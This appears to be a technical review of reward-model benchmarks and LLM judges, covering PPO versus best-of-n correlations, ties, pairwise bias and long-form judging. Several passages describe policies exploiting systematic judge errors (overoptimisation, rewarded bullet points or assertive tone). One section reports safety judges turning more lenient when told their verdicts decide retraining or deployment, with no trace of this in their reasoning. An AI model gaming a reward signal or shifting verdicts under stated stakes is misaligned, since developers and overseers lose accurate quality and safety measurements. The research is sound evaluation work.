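The nine reward models in the first row differ by up to almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them using PPO scored almost the same. The lowest-scoring reward model, at 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2. Tulu also reached 60.3 after DPO on the preference data used to train most of these reward models, so the data or the policy may be limiting the scores. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any decline later in training.

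The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in selection. In PPO, the one with the highest benchmark score raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model trained on reversed preferences did about as well, at 54.2.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72, but this is due to three models with reversed preferences. Without them, the correlation is −0.72 for PPO, compared with 0.65 for selection. The negative correlation mostly reflects the poor PPO results of three other models, which come from a different lineage. The benchmark separated broken reward models from usable ones but could not rank the usable ones by PPO results. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE.

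"Different lineage" here means only different later training of the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The three reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, while the policy was the Allen Institute's Tulu. The team didn't test more distant families in PPO, because a reward model that splits text into tokens differently from the policy is complicated to use.

Three reward models and one policy are not enough to establish a general rule about lineage, though the gap persisted when the team repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which could partly explain the gap, but they didn't test this. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2-7B-Reward raised the Llama chatbot's Arena score by 26 points, the third-best result of the nine, even though it comes from a different model family.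 That experiment used DPO on responses generated before training began, so lineage may matter more when the policy keeps generating new ones.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" for a high-scoring reward model rather than use the finished checkpoint. A developer would start from their own policy or a closely related model, use the high-scoring model's training data and settings, and include prompts like those planned for PPO. For best-of-n selection, Malik and colleagues consider a benchmark a reasonable guide for choosing a ready-made reward model.

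### Why training weakens the link

Benchmark accuracy would be more informative if a reward model's errors were random. Wen and colleagues worked through the case where the score equals true quality plus independent noise, with both following a normal distribution. Their equations reduce to a simple relation between accuracy a and d, the true improvement to expect for each extra point of reward:

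$$d = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\,(a - 0.5)\right)$$

Each extra point of reward would raise true quality by 0.5 points if the reward model were 75% accurate and by 0.9 points if it were 90% accurate. Raising the reward from a less accurate model would still improve quality on average, but by less.

In some of Wen and colleagues' combinations, true quality fell as selection became stronger, which independent noise can't explain. The errors of real reward models must be partly systematic, like the high scores for apologies, and training can shift the policy towards the kinds of response that trigger them.

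Selection can exploit these errors too, but only to a limited extent. Wen and colleagues calculate the KL divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 2.5 for 32. PPO has no such fixed limit, so the policy can keep diverging from the starting model until the penalty or the developer stops it.

Razin and colleagues tested how much it matters whose responses a reward model is judged on. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small model released for research, and an existing reward model served as the truth. They trained five reward models on different mixes of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked every response correctly but gave them all similar scores. The table shows three of the five and the artificial one:

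| Reward model | Accuracy on other models' responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 63% | 66% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 76% | 64% | 0.56 |
| Trained on other models' responses | 76% | 59% | 0.31 |
| Artificial, perfect ranking | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The first reward model is more accurate than the third on the responses that the policy writes, but a benchmark made of other models' responses would rank the third well above the first. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses and low accuracy on the policy's own were poor at training it and tended to cause overoptimisation.

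The last column matters because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. Reward variance measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the policy's likely responses to a prompt. Suppose three equally likely responses score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Training makes the first more likely and the last less likely, each in proportion to its 0.4 gap from the average. If another reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the order is the same but the gaps are only 0.01, so the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time that is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. The variance in the second case is 1,600 times smaller, which raises the bound almost twelvefold if nothing else changes.

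Multiplying every score by 40 would fix this toy example. The team therefore put all their reward models' scores on the same scale before comparing the models, so that variance would reflect how well a model separates the policy's responses and not just the scale of its scores.

The experiment matched the theory. The artificial reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated with the true improvement at 0.83, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. The second correlation is negative only when the artificial model is included, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because less accurate reward models stop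 improving the policy sooner and can then make it worse.

The variance of a reward model's scores doesn't matter in best-of-n selection, because a model that ranks every response correctly always picks the best candidate, however close the scores are. This helps explain why accuracy predicts the results of selection better than the results of training.

Since variance depends on which responses a policy tends to write, the same reward model can suit one policy and not another. Razin and colleagues trained several small Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models that scored from 65% to 91% on RewardBench. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance, and training with it raised the scores it gave the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest true improvement.

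Evidence is mixed on whether testing a reward model on the policy's own responses improves predictions. When Wen and colleagues tried it, the correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error, and the correlation with selection results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Their reward models and policy all started from the same Llama model, so there may have been less mismatch to correct.

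### Later tests and larger policies

A later paper, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), found that its benchmark predicted PPO results well, with correlations above 0.8 for every quality the benchmark measures. It tested ten reward models, trained from two Llama models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs. These reward models differed mainly in size and amount of data, which makes this an easier test than choosing among public reward models with different designs, data and base models.

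Benchmarks that test how well reward models match individual users' tastes have done worse. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three such benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-n results. Benchmarks can therefore also predict selection results poorly, although, judging from these values, the comparison appears to have covered only about six reward models.

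Two studies from 2026 tested generative reward models, which are LLM judges that supply the reward during training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a judge trained to reason before giving its verdict. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B scored 88.5% on RewardBench 2 items split into pairs. The team then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

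The two judges differed in the reasons they gave for correct verdicts. A judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained by that judge could learn to add bullet points rather than sympathy. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. Gemini found a mismatch in 37% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 and 20% of Qwen3-14B's.

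Lai and colleagues propose counting a verdict as correct only if the judge's reasons also match the reference reasons. Across their judges, this stricter score correlated at 0.92 with training results, compared with 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The collapsed run accounts for much of that difference. Across the other six judges, whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations are 0.81 for the stricter score and 0.66 for ordinary accuracy. The stricter score also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference reasons and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them.

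Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that more accurate judges can train worse policies. They trained creative-writing policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and learns from the judge's choice. Some judges reasoned before choosing, and others gave only a verdict. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge was the gold standard. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often on a fixed test at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained higher-rated policies in seven of eight comparisons. The gap was clearly larger than sampling error in five of the eight.

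More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training policies. One reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

These results depend on the gold judge, which was itself a verdict-only model from the same Qwen family and may have shared the other verdict-only judges' preferences. A different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories and favored the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 of them, barely more than half. The gold ratings alone would not have revealed that 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line.

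It is unclear how far these findings apply to the much larger models that companies now train. Frick, Wen, Malik, Lai and their colleagues all used policies with 8 billion parameters, and Razin and colleagues used policies of up to about 3 billion. Raychev and colleagues compared policies of up to 8 billion parameters under one reasoning judge. The gold ratings of the two smallest policies were still close to their best near the end of about 460 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy's ratings peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy's around step 130, then fell. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, in which case developers would need to check quality by other means earlier in the run.

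## Why can a judge that agrees with people still pick the wrong response?

Teams often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset. But to pick the best response, the judge has to tell apart several responses to the same prompt. A judge whose scores correlate well across the dataset can still do this badly, partly because of its output format. A judge that scores each response out of 100 often gives several of them the same score, while a judge that has to name a winner tends to name one even when the responses are equally good.

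### Prompt averages and within-prompt differences

Some prompts get better answers than others. Suppose a judge scores two answers to an easy question and two to a hard one:

| | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, answer A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Easy question, answer B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard question, answer A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hard question, answer B | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.95, yet the judge picks the worse answer to each question. The correlation is high because of the gap in scores between the easy question and the hard one, and that gap doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

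Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates these effects by splitting each score into the average for its prompt and the response's difference from that average. The within-prompt correlation compares only the differences, and in this example it is −1. The global correlation mixes the two parts:

$$r_{\text{global}} = \sqrt{b_J\, b_R}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_J)(1-b_R)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

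Here b_J is the share of the variance in the judge's scores that lies between prompts, b_R is the same share for the reference scores, and r_between is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages. If most of the variance lies between prompts, the within-prompt correlation has little weight.

Landesberg measures the quality of the choices themselves by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

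$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

Each term is an average reference score. Suppose four candidates have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random, which yields 0.74 on average and a recovery of zero. If a judge ties the first two for the top score, the average is 0.80 and the recovery is about 37%.

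### GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses of broadly similar quality. Three came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. The judge, an August 2025 version of GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. It recovered 21% of the possible gain and picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

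About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores came from differences between prompts, so within-prompt agreement contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47 global correlation. The global correlation would still be 0.41 if the judge could not tell responses to the same prompt apart at all, and it would rise only to 0.63 if its within-prompt correlation were perfect.

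Candidates that are easy to reject also inflate the results. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt's candidates, the global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, but the judge was no better at separating the four similar responses.

The reference scores may not represent human opinion. Landesberg used them as given from an earlier data release, apparently the one behind *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). That study replaced human raters with GPT-5, the same version that Landesberg names as the judge. If so, the 0.47 would measure how well GPT-5 agrees with itself under different instructions, and the 21% would not measure how well it picks the responses that people prefer. The split into two parts is valid whoever supplied the labels.

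A smaller test used objective labels, with 32 responses to each of 512 mathematics prompts marked right or wrong. The within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%, so low recovery isn't just a product of the Arena labels. The global correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.38, because most of the variance in these labels was between responses to the same prompt.

Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the Arena prompts:

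| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The newest judge, GPT-5.2, did much better than the rest, though the labels came from a closely related model, which may have helped it. Global correlation and recovery ranked the five judges in the same order. A team that used global correlation to choose among these judges would have chosen well, but it could have greatly overestimated the weaker ones.

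Rescaling a judge's scores can raise the global correlation without improving any of its choices, because the same response stays on top as long as higher scores stay higher. When Landesberg rescaled the five judges' scores to fit the reference scores, the global correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery barely changed.

Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 avoid this problem because each item compares responses to the same prompt. This may be one reason RewardBench 2 scores tracked best-of-16 results fairly well.

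### Ties, and what pairwise judging recovers

In the main test, GPT-5 used only about 20 scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. If it had used 20 scores equally often and at random, only 5% of pairs would have tied, so most responses to the same prompt must have received one of a few scores. In a 500-prompt subset, at least two responses shared the top score 99% of the time, so chance played a part in nearly every choice.

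Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare responses directly, using 7,000 pairs. Pointwise scores tied on 60% of the pairs and recovered 21% of the possible gain, while pairwise verdicts tied on 4% and recovered 61%. When the pointwise scores tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 chose the better response in 78.5% of direct comparisons, so it could often tell apart responses it had scored the same.

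The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy controls, each containing a deliberately bad response. The controls raise recovery for both pairwise and pointwise scoring, so they don't explain the difference between the two. If both methods got every control right and pointwise scoring did no worse than chance on the rest, pairwise recovery without the controls would still be between 51% and 61%.

Evidence on choosing among four responses is mixed. When Landesberg combined the available pairwise verdicts for 3,741 prompts, recovery rose from 21% to 51%. But those verdicts covered all six possible pairs for almost none of the prompts. Two small tests that did compare every pair found the opposite:

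| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, pointwise | Recovery, all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 80% | 69% |

Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens in both tests. The differences are uncertain because there were so few prompts. GPT-5's pointwise recovery of 80% is so far above the 21% in the main test that the two results are hard to compare. Pairwise judging clearly helped with two candidates, but it hasn't been shown to help with four.

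Teams can also reduce ties without switching to pairwise judging. Landesberg had the judge score each response five times and averaged the results, which cut ties for the top score from 99% to 29%. But the share of correct choices rose by only 3 percentage points, so averaging must have broken many of the ties in favor of a worse response.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares taking a judge's most likely score with averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6. Using averages raised GPT-4o's pointwise accuracy on RewardBench from 84% to 88%, and that of the much smaller Llama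 3.1 8B from 72% to 79%. This method requires no extra calls, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

The best format also depended on the judge. GPT-4o reached 90.5% when it compared responses directly, above its best pointwise result, but the smaller judges often did better with pointwise scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing responses requires a stronger model because the judge has to handle both at once.

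### How pairwise comparison can amplify bias

When a pairwise judge compares two equally good responses, an irrelevant feature may decide the verdict. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open-weight judges of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took responses that followed every formatting instruction and rewrote them to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. They told the judges to assess only the formatting, which was equally good in both versions. The judges gave both versions the same score in 85–93% of pairs when they scored each response separately, but called a tie in only 2–7% when they compared the two directly.

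The team also rewrote the losing answers in MT-Bench pairs without changing their content. The rewritten answers then won about 35% of the time under pairwise judging and 9% under pointwise scoring.

A scoring method that barely distinguishes between responses would also produce few reversals, so the lower figure alone doesn't show that pointwise scoring is better. Tripathi and colleagues also measured accuracy, by comparing a response that followed all three formatting instructions with an assertive one that broke one, two or three of them. The assertive tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, especially when the response broke only one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same.

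*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. When the judges scored two responses separately on a 10-point scale, the average gap between the scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both judges still picked winners when they compared the responses directly, but they often changed their verdicts on repeated runs when the separate scores were nearly equal.

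These results are consistent with Landesberg's. Forcing a judge to choose between responses reveals real differences that pointwise scores miss, but it also makes the judge pick a winner when the differences are trivial. Which effect is larger depends on the candidates. Eight samples from one model may differ mainly in whether their answers are right, while two versions of a chatbot may differ mainly in tone.

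Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, also found that pairwise comparison amplifies a preference for long and authoritative answers. To counter this, they had the judge reason about each response separately before comparing the two. This improved pairwise results on LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges, and beat pointwise judging on MT-Bench.

### Checklists and listwise tests

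The criteria a judge is given can matter more than whether it scores responses one at a time or compares them. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had models write eight solutions to each problem and tried several ways of picking one. Their own method runs a knockout tournament between the solutions. Five copies of the judge vote on each match. Each copy compares the two solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness, in both orders. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions and GPT-5-mini was the judge. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of hard academic questions.

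| Method of choosing | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam (subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 |
| Reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 |
| Pointwise, five yes-or-no checks by aspect | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 |
| Pairwise, five votes on "which is better?" | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 |
| Pairwise, five votes by aspect | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 |

Comparing solutions aspect by aspect beat yes-or-no checks on the same aspects in all 15 combinations of solution-writing model and test. The yes-or-no checks, in turn, beat a general "which is better?" comparison in nine of the ten combinations where both were used. On these problems, naming the aspects helped more than switching from judging solutions one at a time to comparing them in pairs.

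Guan and Du chose the reward model in the table, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, because it led RewardBench 2, but it did little better than taking the most common answer. To achieve its gains, the tournament needs 70 judge calls for eight solutions, compared with 40 for the yes-or-no checks, and up to about four times as many input tokens. Most of the tests have checkable answers, so the results may not hold for essays or summaries.

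Checklists also helped in *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well judges assess whether responses follow instructions. The test is listwise, meaning that the judge orders several responses rather than only two. For each of 842 instructions, one model wrote eight responses, and people or programs checked them against a list of requirements. A response counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other does and at least one more. Kendall's correlation then measures how well the judge's order matches these comparisons, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation.

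With the checklist, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609, the highest of the judges, while people scored 0.755. Without it, judges compared each pair of responses as a whole and did worse. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.395 to 0.288 and GPT-5-mini from 0.519 to 0.456. No reward model scored above 0.2, and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.133.

A listwise test resembles training more closely than a test on single pairs does, because many training methods use the order of all the responses. To see whether it also predicts how well judges pick the best response, Wen, Niu and colleagues had 15 judges choose among eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. Their benchmark predicted the results better than earlier instruction-following benchmarks did, though some of that advantage is probably due to labelling the benchmark and the new instructions with the same procedure.

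A judge can be tested on lists of responses without having to rank them, and asking for a ranking can cause problems. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 judges rank three responses, then replaced one of the responses and asked for a new ranking. The judges reversed the order of the two unchanged responses in 7–17% of cases.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will decide

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a judge why an evaluation is taking place changes its verdicts. Three open-weight judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) each labelled the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under four system prompts. One prompt gave no context. Of the other three, one stated that models with low scores would be retrained, one that they would be withdrawn, and one that models with high scores would be deployed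 to millions of users.

The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlight was on subtly harmful responses to prompts from HarmBench, a safety test set. DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of these responses unsafe without context and 23.3% when its prompt mentioned deployment. The team had expected the mention of deployment to make judges stricter.

The typical effect was much smaller. The paper reports average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points across HarmBench and a second safety set, WildGuard, but its detailed results give averages of only 0.3 to 2.6 points for the same combinations of judge and prompt. The overall fall was about 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard. The paper also counts 58 of 72 results as lenient, including those with no change, but in the detailed results 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 did not change.

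The experiment doesn't show that the stated consequences caused the shift, because the team never tried adding a sentence of similar length that mentioned an evaluation but no consequences. Threats and rewards both tended to make the judges more lenient, so any added text about an evaluation might have had the same effect.

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal the bias. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably turn up occasionally in discussions of harmful requests, so finding none may mean the search missed some of the reasoning.

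The safest course for a team is to leave consequences out of the prompt and test the judge with the exact prompt it will use in production. A uniform shift of 2 points would matter little when comparing two versions of a product, but it could push a score across a fixed safety threshold.

### Choosing a format for each use

In a pilot by Landesberg with 24 prompts and four responses from a single model, GPT-4.1-mini had a global correlation of 0.70, but selecting responses with it recovered only 2% of the possible gain. When pointwise scores often tie, pairwise judging is worth trying, preferably with named aspects and with each pair judged in both orders. Averaging score probabilities is a cheaper first step where the provider makes them available. A team can check whether either method helps by measuring how much of the possible gain it recovers on the team's own candidate responses.

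PPO needs scores that differ between responses, so an LLM judge that often gives responses the same score is poorly suited to it unless checklists or averaged probabilities separate them. Pairwise verdicts suit DPO, but a policy trained on them may learn to use the assertive tone that swayed the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' tests.

Pointwise scores are usually enough to decide whether to release a system. In Landesberg and Narayan, a cheap judge's scores, adjusted using a sample of GPT-5 labels, ranked pairs of systems correctly 94% of the time. The adjustment failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31, so each new system needs some labels of its own.

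Pairwise judging can help when two versions are very close, if the judge can declare ties. Comparing the versions directly is safer than comparing each with a third system, because judges sometimes prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) also found that the choice of third system matters as much as the choice of judge.

In monitoring, a judge usually has to assess each response on its own, because there is no second response to compare. Yes-or-no questions about specific faults work better for this than a general score out of 100, because each answer can trigger its own action. But judges are better at confirming that a response meets a requirement than at spotting a violation. On IF-RewardBench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.91 out of 1 for identifying requirements that responses had met and 0.68 for identifying those they had broken.

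## Do results on short answers hold for long ones?

Most judge benchmarks contain answers of a few paragraphs, while many AI products now write whole reports. Responses average 195 tokens in RewardBench, 312 in RewardBench 2 and 446 (about 330 English words) in JudgeBench. On long reports, judges have agreed with people in roughly half to two thirds of comparisons, which is lower than most scores on short benchmarks. Length explains only part of the difficulty, and in several of these tests experts agreed with each other no more often than the judges agreed with people.

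### LongJudgeBench

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* introduced LongJudgeBench in June 2026. The benchmark's documents average about 9,250 tokens, some twenty times the length of JudgeBench's responses. Two of its six datasets consist of research reports, and the others contain scientific surveys, creative writing, clinical reviews and long worked solutions that end in a checkable answer. The reference labels come from people with relevant training, who scored, ranked or compared the documents. Lengths vary widely, with half of the worked solutions under 1,700 tokens and the median survey at about 36,000.

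The team tested seven models, all older than the strongest judges of December 2026, and ran one of them with and without its reasoning mode. Each judged the documents with no help, with a rubric, with a reference (such as a model answer or an expert's report), and with both. The best of these 32 combinations, Qwen3-Max with a reference, matched 67% of the labels, and the mean across all 32 was 56%. GPT-5.2 averaged 46% without help, although it was the best of five judges in Landesberg's test on chatbot responses.

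Chance isn't strictly 50% here, so a mean of 56% may be further above guessing than it looks. For research reports, the judge scores each one alone, and the team checks whether the higher score in each pair went to the report that people rated higher. If the judge gives both reports the same score, it is wrong unless the human scores also tie exactly. If people never tie, a judge that gives every report 8 out of 10 has an accuracy of zero. A judge that ties 40% of pairs and gets 70% of the others right has an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, even though it does much better than a coin flip on the pairs it doesn't tie.

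Relying on a single measure can be misleading, because accuracy and rank correlation can favor different models. On one set of research reports, GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 35% without help, compared with 51% for GLM-5.1, but its scores had a slightly higher rank correlation with the human ones (0.35 against 0.29).

A few results on the scientific surveys are worse than chance. With a rubric, GPT-5.2 ordered only 20% of pairs as the experts did for content quality, and its rank correlation with the experts was −0.34. It may have preferred the surveys that experts liked least, or it may have reversed the ranking scale, in which 1 meant best.

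Disagreement among experts also limits how high judges can score. Three experts scored each report in DeepResearch Bench, the source of the other set of research reports, and their agreement with one another was 68%. Judges with a rubric averaged 71% agreement with the experts' mean scores, so they may have little room left to improve on that dataset.

### Contradictory and missing verdicts

Position bias was often severe. The table shows how often judges without help contradicted themselves when the team swapped the order of two creative texts or two clinical reviews:

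| Judge | Creative writing | Clinical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43% | 39% |
| GLM-5.1 | 18% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 11% | 23% |

GPT-4o-mini is one of the few judges with comparable results on short answers. Its rates were lower in Norman and colleagues' study, at 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench, but the tasks differ as well as the lengths. The creative texts in each pair are similar in length and have no obvious errors, so the judge has to choose based on style and originality.

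Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge but not the most accurate. If the judges declared no ties, its 56% accuracy on creative writing implies that it was right on about 57% of the pairs where its two verdicts agreed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's two verdicts disagreed far more often, but it was right on about 72% of the pairs where they agreed. A team that used DeepSeek and discarded contradictory verdicts would get more accurate labels, but for only 38% of the pairs.

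Some judges returned no usable verdict. The four surveys on a topic total about 115,000 tokens on average, and adding a rubric and a reference can push the prompt past a model's context limit. Judges also refused to score some reports that discussed criminal law. LongJudgeBench counts both kinds of failure as wrong. In a product, these failures are easier to handle than a wrong verdict because software can detect them and send the document to another judge.

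### Rubrics and reference answers

The effect of a rubric or reference depends heavily on the task. This table averages accuracy over the eight judges, counting the model with two modes twice:

| Task | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Research reports (RealDeepResearch) | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Surveys, structure | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
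| Surveys, content | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Worked solutions | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
| Clinical reviews, insight | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – | – |

Reference answers helped most with worked solutions, where they let the judge compare final answers instead of working out the right one itself. Worked solutions account for about three quarters of the average gain. Across the other tasks, references added only about 2 points.

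Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where people had scored each report on four qualities and combined the scores using weights. A rubric that follows the same scheme brings the judge's scoring closer to how people produced the labels. It probably also reduces ties, since weighted totals are rarely equal. Fewer ties would raise accuracy even if the judge were no better at assessing the reports. But the average rank correlation also rose, from 0.37 to 0.49, so rubrics improved the judge's ranking of the reports too.

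More specific rubrics seem to work better. *ReportLogic* (2026) compared judges given no rubric, a general rubric, and a rubric with checks specific to each comparison. Agreement with human preferences was lowest with no rubric and highest with the specific one. People also agreed more with each other when they used the specific rubric.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased judges' agreement with each other but not with people. A team therefore needs some human verdicts to tell whether rewriting a rubric has helped.

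Another option is to judge long answers against yes-or-no criteria. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked research reports against detailed criteria. Their agreement with people was measured by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies each type of verdict and has a maximum of 1. Scores were 0.72–0.76 when each criterion was either met or unmet, and 0.53–0.57 when partial credit was possible. Some of the drop is automatic, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts but only 0.33 with three. Partial credit made agreement worse even after allowing for that.

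*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested yes-or-no criteria on answers to legal research questions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the majority of three attorneys on 87% of 341 criteria, while two attorneys agreed with each other on 83%. This comparison favours the models, because a majority verdict is more stable than one attorney's. Agreement of 83% between any two of the three attorneys implies that each matches the majority about 92% of the time, though this figure is higher because the majority includes the attorney's own vote.

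Errors on individual criteria could add up to a wrong overall verdict. An answer passes Legal Research Bench only if it meets every criterion, and GPT-5.4, as the judge, wrongly failed about one in ten of the criteria that attorneys passed. If those errors were independent, it would fail more than half of the fully correct answers. But it matched the attorneys' overall verdict on 87% of 45 answers, so its errors were probably concentrated in a few of them. The benchmark's model answers average 536 words, so these results are better evidence about grading with expert checklists than about grading long reports.

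### Is a longer document harder to judge?

LongJudgeBench divided each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges without help. Accuracy generally fell as length increased on the surveys, worked solutions and RealDeepResearch. On DeepResearch Bench, it peaked in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer creative texts, and the clinical reviews showed no clear pattern.

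Even where accuracy fell, something other than length may have been the cause. Each survey topic has four surveys: one written by people, averaging 23,000 tokens; two by elaborate AI systems, averaging 42,000 and 47,000; and one by a simple system, averaging 2,200. The shortest pairs therefore tend to consist of the human survey and the simple system's, and the longest of the two elaborate systems' surveys. The longest pairs may be harder to judge because the surveys are closer in quality. Similarly, a worked solution may be long because the problem is hard.

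In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models found errors in short stock and industry reports with an F1 score of 58–60%, but scored only 10–17% on company bylaws and prospectuses, the longest documents. F1 is high only when a model finds most errors and raises few false alarms. Bylaws and prospectuses differ from stock reports in much more than length, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to length.

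An LLM judge can be about as accurate on long answers as on short ones when its task stays the same. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) had a judge check 500 individual facts in answers to short and long questions. It was right about 92% of the time on short answers and 94% on long ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking one fact is much the same task in an answer of any length, whereas rating a whole report requires the judge to decide which of many strengths and faults matter.

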